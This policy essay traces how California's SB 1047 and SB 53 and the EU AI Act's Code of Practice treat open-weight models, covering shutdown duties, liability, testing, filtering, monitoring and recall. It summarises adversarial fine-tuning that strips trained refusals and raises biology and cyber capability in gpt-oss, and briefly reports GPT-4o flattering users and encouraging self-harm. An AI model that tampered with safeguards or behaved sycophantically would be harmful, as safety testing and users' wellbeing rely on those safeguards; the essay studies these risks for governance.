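Amendments of 18 June, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), were clearer. They required a developer to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the requirement did not cover copies that others had downloaded. The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

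In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that SB 1047's kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". She wrote that people who build on open models would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared that the programs they downloaded might be deleted. The next day, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a similar argument in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system that its developer could turn off at any time.

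Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) told Lofgren that a developer had no duty to shut down a model it had open-sourced. Marcus gave Li the same answer in *Dear Fei-Fei*. They were right about the bill as it stood in August. Li's and Lofgren's fear of shutdowns was more realistic for products built on closed models, which the developer can switch off.

### Foreseeing what other people will do

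A second objection was that developers can't predict how others will use or change their models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open-source AI, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that the developer of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note with it. They thought it was equally unreasonable to expect open-source developers to control their users, and said that trying to would harm users' privacy. They objected especially to the requirement to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives as well as the original model.

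Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes a stronger objection from Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model".

The comparison to a word processor is imperfect because SB 1047 required developers to consider only whether their model could cause or enable a few extreme harms, not to foresee every crime. They could test for much of that before release by having experts fine-tune the model and try to make it help with a weapon. Still, no test can cover every technique or dataset that people might use years later, and a developer that has published the weights can't respond when a new one appears.

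Wiener's main answer was to make heavy modifiers responsible for their own versions. The point at which responsibility moved from the original developer changed several times:

| Version of SB 1047 | When responsibility moved to the modifier |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Never, unless the new model was entirely independently trained |
| Early June 2024 | Fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute |
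| 18 June 2024 | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August 2024 | Fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million |

The June threshold was very high, at about nine times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that original developers could guarantee a model's safety after others had retrained it that much. They cited guidance from OpenAI that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

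Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards using a tiny fraction of the compute that would make them responsible for the result. The committee responded by letting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the threshold starting in 2027.

Sunny Gandhi, who worked for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that the $10 million threshold protected open-source developers, because anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning would take over responsibility from the original developer. This was true, but the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations already shifted responsibility for large fine-tuning projects. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's thresholds for new models suggest, then 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference until prices fell by two-thirds.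 After that, it would have spared some modifiers from becoming developers under the bill, presumably leaving the original developer responsible for their versions.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, made a different mistake in a letter of 2 August. It claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. But under the June text, only someone who fine-tuned a covered model above the compute threshold became its developer. A start-up making small changes to a downloaded model had no developer's duties. Those stayed with the company that released the model, so the clause was a much bigger problem for Meta, which released Llama, than for the start-ups using it.

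The August amendments did more to address the foreseeability objection. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to avoid the listed harms, rather than provide the "reasonable assurance" that earlier drafts had required. A developer that had tested sensibly could then argue that nobody could have predicted what a particular modifier did. But the bill left open whether publishing a model with known dangerous abilities could ever count as reasonable care.

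### Liability and the decision to publish

Lofgren wrote that small companies had access to advanced AI because bigger companies made their models available. If the law held those bigger companies liable when someone misused a model downstream, she argued, their "natural response" would be to stop releasing open-source models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents' ultimate fear was that companies like Meta would close off their models, leaving nothing for start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own.

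Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told lawmakers that SB 1047 would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition acknowledged that the bill wouldn't ban any existing open-source model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the bill an attack on open source in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz published an interview predicting that legal risk would crush open-source AI research in the United States.

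Wiener had already replied to the investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He argued that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model's size. He wrote that SB 1047's liability was much narrower because only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

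The first half of this was a good answer to anyone who thought developers had no liability without SB 1047. The second half seems to have gone beyond the bill's text. The June version required harm or an imminent threat before a court could order a shutdown or award damages, but not for civil penalties. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually limit what users can recover. That is also true, but a hospital attacked with someone else's copy of a model has no contract with the developer.

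Wiener's August reply to Lofgren defended the shutdown clause at length but didn't directly answer her point about downstream liability. Some of his supporters were more willing to defend the effect on open releases. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's argument that open models pose risks of irreversible harm. Bengio said developers couldn't remedy these risks with "a trivial box-checking exercise" such as forbidding illegal activity in their terms of service.

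On that view, a law that discouraged a company from publishing a model capable of helping someone kill thousands of people would be working as intended. Lofgren conceded that such risks might justify the precautions, but she thought current evidence suggested otherwise and cited the federal government's July 2024 advice to monitor open models without restricting them. Much of the argument about liability was a disagreement about how dangerous the next open models would be, which the bill's wording couldn't settle.

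### The August amendments and what they left

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante's account for a European legal newsletter. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications. Kohler adds that the final bill adopted the reasonable-care standard and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

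The limits on shutdown were widely reported, but the remaining duties confused people. By Kohler's account, the final bill also regulated derivatives. Developers had to take care to avoid causing or enabling critical harm, and take reasonable steps to ensure that people could trace harm from a derivative back to that derivative. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state could hold developers liable for harm from models "they directly control". Under that description alone, developers would have had little liability for downloaded copies.

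A late version of SB 1047 also required the developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. For published weights, the developer could have had to keep it forever, as with the audit reports in Illinois's law. SB 53 sets a fixed five-year period instead.

In MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), one critic still thought the final bill was "highly likely" to apply to open-source AI and could stop developers from releasing such models or even training them. Lemley agreed that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but expected compliance to remain a significant burden. Both readings were reasonable, because developers still had to consider what other people's copies of their models might do, even though the amendments had removed the impossible duty to shut those copies down.

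The power to change the thresholds also remained in dispute. In their August letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face warned that start-ups and universities would soon exceed a fixed threshold, and asked for regular updates in consultation with the open-source community. The June text already required annual updates from 2027 that took account of that community's views, but it fixed the $100 million cost threshold for new models, which the regulator couldn't lower. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to Newsom, still objected that nothing required the state to update the thresholds as AI proved safe.

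The three organisations had also asked Wiener to broaden the definition of open-source AI, because many developers release models with some legal or technical limits. The definition still carried no exemption, so broadening it would only have brought more models within the advisory committee's work.

### Newsom's remark and his veto

On 17 September, twelve days before his decision, Newsom discussed the bill at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. The law firm Covington & Burling quotes him as worrying about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) doesn't include the words about open source, but reports his concern for California's competitiveness and his attempt to separate demonstrable risks of AI from hypothetical ones.

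The bill's opponents were already using the phrase "chilling effect". The coalition letter that R Street published had warned of a chilling effect on research, and *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom for a veto, had warned of a "downstream chilling effect". Eight members of Congress had also urged Newsom to veto the bill, Fortune (2024) reported, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

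The veto message doesn't mention open source. Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

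An exemption for open-weight models would not have addressed any of these objections. If anything, the argument about smaller models was a reason to cover more of them, including many that developers already published openly. Judging by the message alone, open source played no part in the veto.

There is good reason to doubt that Newsom's veto message fully explains his decision. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, also leaves out small, specialised models, and takes no more account of where a model is used than SB 1047 did. If those had been his decisive objections, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The biggest difference between the two bills is how much they require of developers, which is more consistent with his remarks at Dreamforce than with his veto message.

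Ng treated the veto as a win for his side in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Mozilla told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out those building on open source, from Meta to academics and nonprofits. Both had an interest in making these claims. The evidence shows at most that open source was one part of Newsom's worry about burdening California's AI industry, and that he had heard the open-source argument and repeated it in public. No one can know whether he would have signed a version that exempted open-weight models, but the competitiveness argument would still have applied to OpenAI and Google, which also opposed the bill.

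### The working group and the drafts of SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he had asked several experts to help California develop its approach to frontier AI. Li, who had criticized the bill in August, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report on 17 June 2025.

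The group recommended more public disclosure by developers, outside evaluation of models, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It considered training compute a useful starting point for deciding which models to cover, but advised against relying on it alone. Developers can take measures such as disclosing test results and protecting employees whether or not they publish a model's weights, so the group could recommend the same measures for everyone without reopening the argument about kill switches.

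Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as little more than a statement that the Legislature intended to write safeguards for frontier models. In February he added two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Lofgren had supported both while opposing SB 1047.

The main change came on 9 July, three weeks after the working group's report, when Wiener added requirements for developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports and to report critical incidents. He didn't bring back the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, or responsibility for derivatives. The July version included independent audits from 2030, but amendments in early September removed them. A September committee analysis listed the other concessions, including the higher revenue threshold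 and the lower maximum penalty. The Legislature passed the bill on 13 September.

After the veto, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, described SB 1047's safeguards as mostly "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That understated the bill, which included a reasonable-care standard and liability for catastrophic harm, but it is a fair summary of what SB 53 requires of large developers.

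SB 53's drafters made one small change to correct a flaw in SB 1047. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible, but the Assembly committee's staff noticed that this information might have come from another advanced AI model. SB 53's version of the exclusion does not count foundation models as a public source.

SB 53 met much milder opposition than SB 1047. Meta described it as a step towards balanced regulation, though it saw room for improvement. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that the law took some account of start-ups' needs but still objected to regulating how companies develop AI. The open-source groups that had written to Wiener in 2024 don't appear to have run a comparable campaign against SB 53. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an interview for TechCrunch, Zeff (2025) recalls that a San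 Francisco hacker house had celebrated the end of SB 1047 a year earlier with a "Veto Party".

### Whether an exemption became unnecessary

| Objection | SB 1047 clause it attacked | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can shut down copies they don't hold | Full shutdown, limited from June 2024 to models the developer controlled | Dropped |
| A developer can't foresee every fine-tune | Tests and safeguards covering derivatives | Dropped; large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk |
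| Liability would deter release | Damages, deletion orders and penalties linked to development cost | Narrowed to penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| The law could block an open release | Ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Dropped, unless the developer's own framework promises not to release such a model |
| Officers could face perjury charges over safety certifications | Certification under penalty of perjury, removed in August 2024 | Dropped; civil rules against materially false statements remain |
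| A state agency could move the thresholds | Power to revise the definition of a covered model | Narrowed; the Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
| A compute threshold will catch start-ups and universities | 10^26 operations, later combined with a $100 million cost threshold | Kept at 10^26, with lighter duties for developers below $500 million in revenue |
| The definition of open-source AI is too narrow | Definition used for the advisory committee | Dropped, along with the committee |

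One explanation for the quieter reception is that SB 53 no longer required anything open-weight developers couldn't do, so they didn't need an exemption. The table mostly supports this, since none of the remaining reporting duties requires developers to control other people's computers.

Removing the shutdown duty can't have been enough by itself, however. By the end of June 2024, Wiener had already limited it to models the developer controlled, and the fiercest criticism came after that. Some critics had missed the change, but Mozilla and Lemley still saw problems after the August amendments. The deeper concern was developers' responsibility for what other people did with a model, and SB 53 was the first version to remove that responsibility.

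The difference in duties between the two bills explains why open-source groups fought SB 1047 but kept quiet about SB 53 better than the compute threshold does. They may have kept quiet because no open-weight model was known to have reached SB 53's threshold in mid-2025. But Wiener had written in July 2024 that no publicly released model had used that much compute, and the same groups still fought SB 1047. They objected to how SB 1047 would affect future models, which could exceed SB 53's threshold too.

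SB 53 left out the liability that SB 1047 would have created, but developers can still be liable for open releases under ordinary tort law, which was Wiener's point to the investors. A plaintiff might use a developer's published risk assessment to show that it knew about the danger. SB 53 therefore removes only part of the legal risk that might deter a company from publishing weights.

Wiener could treat open and closed models alike because SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk and lets them decide which models to release. This suited open-source developers but dropped the precaution that Bengio thought irreversible releases needed. Calls since 2026 to strengthen the law could revive the dispute. If California again required developers to prevent harm from altered copies, developers who publish weights would have the same reason to ask for an exemption as in 2024.

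## Meeting the duties once anyone can download the weights

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still write reports and answer the AI Office's questions, but it can't change, monitor or switch off other people's copies. Most of the safety work that the EU AI Act requires for systemic-risk models therefore has to happen before release, as does most of what a large developer might promise in its SB 53 framework.

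| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model as users could alter it | Test again, with no power to change existing copies |
| Mitigation | Choose the training data and train in safeguards | Protect only the developer's own service |
| Security of weights | Guard against theft | Nothing left to guard |
| Monitoring | Set up channels for reports | Watch the developer's own service and public sources |
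| Incident reporting | Report incidents in training and internal use | Report whatever the developer hears about |
| Correction | Fix the model | Publish a new version that nobody has to install |
| Withdrawal and recall | Decide not to publish | Take down official downloads |

SB 53 leaves the methods to the developer, so the detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The chapter binds only the companies that sign it, and it matters only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the chapter. The chapter covers both open and closed models, but a few provisions deal specifically with downloadable weights.

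### Testing the model that users could make

People who download the weights get the model without the filters and monitoring of a closed service, and they can retrain it. Testing the version the developer ships may therefore show little more than how well the model refuses, while the danger depends on what it can do once it stops refusing.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, show how much an altered version of a model can differ from the released one. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. An altered version scored above OpenAI's human-expert baseline of about 20%.

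The Code requires signatories to allow for such changes. Their tests must match the "model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", meaning how much a realistic attacker could get out of the model. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and must suit how the developer releases the model. On a plain reading, a signatory that published weights after testing only the shipped version would break these commitments. SB 53 has no such rule, so a large developer could write in its framework that it tests only the shipped version, and it would comply as long as it ran those tests.

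The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most systemic risks, and signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators as well. By the time they place the model on the market, they must give the AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. This is a modest concession for a closed model, because the developer can still change or withdraw it. But the full test results for an open-weight model could arrive three weeks after release, when the developer can no longer alter or recall the copies people have downloaded.

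Even a good test of an altered model can miss something. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, describes these tests as giving a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its own attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst case. A lower bound is the right description, because someone with better data or methods might get further than the testers did. The Code deals with this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for weak testing, later improvements in capability and failed safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin for open releases, so a capability that would be tolerable behind a controlled service could be too dangerous to publish.

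### What OpenAI found when it altered gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed test of this kind by a developer. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and computing worth millions of dollars, but who couldn't have built such a model from scratch. It left out AI self-improvement, a third danger it tracks, because it judged the model far from a high level of that ability.

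They compared the altered versions with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

**Biology.** The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, although on most tests at least one of the others came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

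**Cybersecurity.** Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model failed mainly at general skills such as managing its time and using tools, which the extra training did little to improve.

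OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study supports that decision reasonably well. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it published some results unfavourable to the model, and an outside organisation took part in some of the tests. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated the altered gpt-oss's lead over those models. That strengthens their conclusion that the release added little new risk.

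The margin was thin, however. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so gpt-oss was acceptable partly because it was behind OpenAI's best models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach that level. They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to the models available at the time. Each release in a series could look harmless by that standard, but together they could still make something very dangerous available to everyone.

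Few developers have publicly reported a fine-tuning test like OpenAI's. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. Their examples are mostly from 2025, so they may have missed more recent tests.

### Safeguards that survive release

The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but anyone running their own copy can leave the filter out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but they are fragile. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods for making trained safeguards resist tampering had held up for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers tested them.

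A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms linked to hazardous biology, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of these documents to another AI model, which decided which to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

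They then tested the models on a public set of biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the version of the test that was hardest to game, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they about matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, unrelated text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but didn't affect the filtered models.

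These results have limits:

- By the usual formula, each model used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Models that come under these duties are far larger.
- The filtered models could still answer the questions when the relevant text was in front of them, as it would be if they had a search tool. Adding other safeguards helped, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text.
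- The 300 million tokens amount to less than a thousandth of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much computing and think the real obstacle for an attacker would be getting good data. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

OpenAI had less success with a milder filter, which roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without that filtering, and found no clear effect on gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. The two results are compatible, since a model can learn a great deal from the half that remains, but they show that a developer can't rely on filtering without checking how well it worked.

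Research in 2026 has been encouraging, though none of it used a frontier language model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters, restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences. This filtering impaired larger models more than smaller ones on tasks involving viruses. If the same were true of language models, filtering would become more useful as they grew.

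Filtering may suit biology better than cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A developer would struggle to sell programmers a model stripped of everything it might use to find security flaws.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer has to filter the data before the main training run, often before it knows whether the finished model will be dangerous. If tests just before release reveal a dangerous ability, the surest remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch. The developer could instead offer the full model only through its own service and publish the weights of a filtered one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar split for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a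 fully capable one for trusted users.

### Guarding weights until publication

The Act sets no end point for its cybersecurity duty on open-weight models, but the Code does. Signatories must protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Before then, they need to plan for insiders and outside attackers, including groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. The measures include keeping a register of every copy of the weights and checking the backgrounds of staff with access to them.

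The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights are already downloadable. Presumably, nobody gains much by stealing a model when they can download a better one for free. Each strong open release lowers the security that the Code requires for weaker closed models. Closed developers benefit most, because they would otherwise have to guard their weights indefinitely. A model that only equals the best open one isn't exempt, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming.

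This exemption covers only the security of the weights, so the developer must still evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents.

A separate provision reduces some of that other work for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A signatory can skip independent evaluation before release if the model scores no higher than a suitable reference model and has no materially greater risks. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The signatory must also have enough information to assess the reference model, and downloading a rival's weights wouldn't be enough by itself.

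Developers would struggle to use a closed model as the safety reference for an open one, even if they were publishing the same model they had been selling as a service. The Code lists the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk, and both change when the weights become public.

### Monitoring copies from outside

Signatories must monitor a model for as long as they make it available. The Code doesn't require them to see every use, and many of the methods it suggests also work for open-weight models, including feedback forms, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of social media, forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of how people are using the model. A developer that also runs the model in its own products must monitor it there.

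Tse and colleagues suggest that developers treat abuse of a comparable paid service as a clue to how people may be using downloaded copies. A company like Moonshot, which sells access to the models it publishes, could do this, but the sample would be biased because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records.

Developers can observe much less when people run models locally. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of models on their own computers, away from the monitoring that cloud services make possible. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them altered versions of other models. A developer can search those public pages for versions of its own model, but it won't find modified copies that people keep private.

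Developers can also build a hidden signature into a model to recognise its outputs or models derived from it. Casper and colleagues explain that users can switch off signatures that special software adds as the model generates text. Signatures inside the weights are harder to remove, but researchers still struggle to make them both durable and hard to notice. Even a perfect signature would help only after someone had found the output or the derived model.

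Open release does make one part of monitoring easier. The Code requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of their model, and it lists publishing the weights as one way to do this. Researchers can then study the model without applying to the developer or relying on its service.

Publishing the weights may not fulfil the whole duty, though, because evaluators are also entitled to the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", if one exists. OpenAI made such versions of gpt-oss and didn't release them. A signatory in that position would have to offer evaluators controlled access, or argue that evaluators could make an equivalent version from the public weights.

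### Incidents the developer may never hear about

Suppose someone uses a private copy of an open-weight model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital can see the intrusion but probably not which model the attacker used, and the developer has no record of the conversation. Unless the police seize the attacker's computer or the attacker boasts about it, the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

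Under the Code, signatories have to look for such cases. They must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and modifiers how to report problems. Once they know that their model was involved, directly or indirectly, they have a fixed time to send the AI Office a first report:

| Harm | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
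| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if a signatory suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood", so it can't wait for proof. The signatory must eventually explain the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output, but for a downloaded copy those inputs are on someone else's machine. The Code requires only the information signatories have and lets them record what is missing, so an honest report on a private copy could be very short.

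SB 53's definition of an incident fits open weights less well. In the text AGORA reproduces, one category is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights. Little would count as unauthorized once anyone may download the weights and, usually, change them.

The Code has a similar gap. It counts the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, but defines that theft as taking them from "their secure storage", which public weights no longer have. The gap matters less in the EU because the Code's other categories depend on the harm, regardless of how someone got the model.

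California's SB 53 sets different conditions for reporting, and the developer might not have to report the hospital attack even if it knew all about it. If a person directed the attack throughout, the law's human oversight condition would probably rule it out as a catastrophic risk. It also wouldn't count as a loss of control, because the model did what its user wanted.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Victims and security researchers may often know more than the developer about harm from downloaded copies. But they can report only incidents that meet the same definition, and they too have to work out which model was responsible.

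### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling a model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to use it.

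Signatories have to keep checking whether a model's risks are still acceptable. They must update their report to the AI Office if, for example, a serious incident occurs or people start using the model in a materially different way. If the risks become unacceptable, the Code requires them to restrict, "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". An open-weight developer may therefore still have to reassess a model long after losing the power to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

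Article 93 of the Act also lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses can face a fine. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions are easy to apply to models. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching more people, while recall aims to get back or disable the copies people already have.

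A developer that withdraws a model can delete the weights from its own pages, stop selling access and ask Hugging Face to remove other copies. Companies that care about their legal position would probably stop using the model, and casual users would find it harder to get. Casper and colleagues agree that ending official access can make a model much less accessible, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

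Withdrawal would work better against very large models. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a personal computer has. Most people who want to use it need a company to run it for them, and such companies are easier to find than private copies. Tse and colleagues also think the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering these models takes so much hardware and skill, but those groups are also the most likely to have kept a copy.

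A recall request goes to the developer, which usually doesn't know who holds the weights and can't disable them, so it has almost no effect on private copies. Changing the licence, one of the restrictions the Code suggests, affects only later downloads if the original licence was irrevocable, as Apache 2.0 is. A stricter original licence gives the developer more control. Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosting companies to have an agreement with Moonshot to offer the model commercially, so Moonshot could refuse new agreements and perhaps end existing ones. This requirement disqualifies Kimi K3 from the EU's open-source exemptions, but it would make a withdrawal more effective.

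A developer can also release a model in stages, which preserves its power to withdraw the model until it publishes the weights. The Code lists staged release among its safety measures and gives the example of "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of concerns about misuse. It first gave access to vetted security partners, then opened the model to more users through its service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While users can reach a model only through the developer's service, the developer can watch how they behave and cut them off. Moonshot had the same opportunity in the twelve days between selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, but such a short period would reveal only the misuse that people attempt right away.

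## Who answers for modified copies

Many people who download an open-weight model fine-tune it on their own data, merge its weights with another model's, or compress it to run on smaller machines, then publish the result. The original developer can't supervise these versions, so it matters when modifiers take on duties of their own. In the EU, that depends mainly on how much training the modifier did. SB 53 has no separate rule for modifiers, so their duties depend on two of its definitions.

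### The EU's one-third rule

According to a recital of the AI Act, people can modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when they become the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modifier's training used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

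The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more compute. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

The rule covers only outsiders, so the original developer remains responsible for any further training that it does itself or has someone else do for it.

When a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model used, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't.

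| Original model | Modifier's threshold (FLOP) | New training text needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, compute known | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion tokens |
| Systemic-risk model of the same size, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, compute known | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Ordinary model with the same active size as DeepSeek-V3, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 150 billion tokens |

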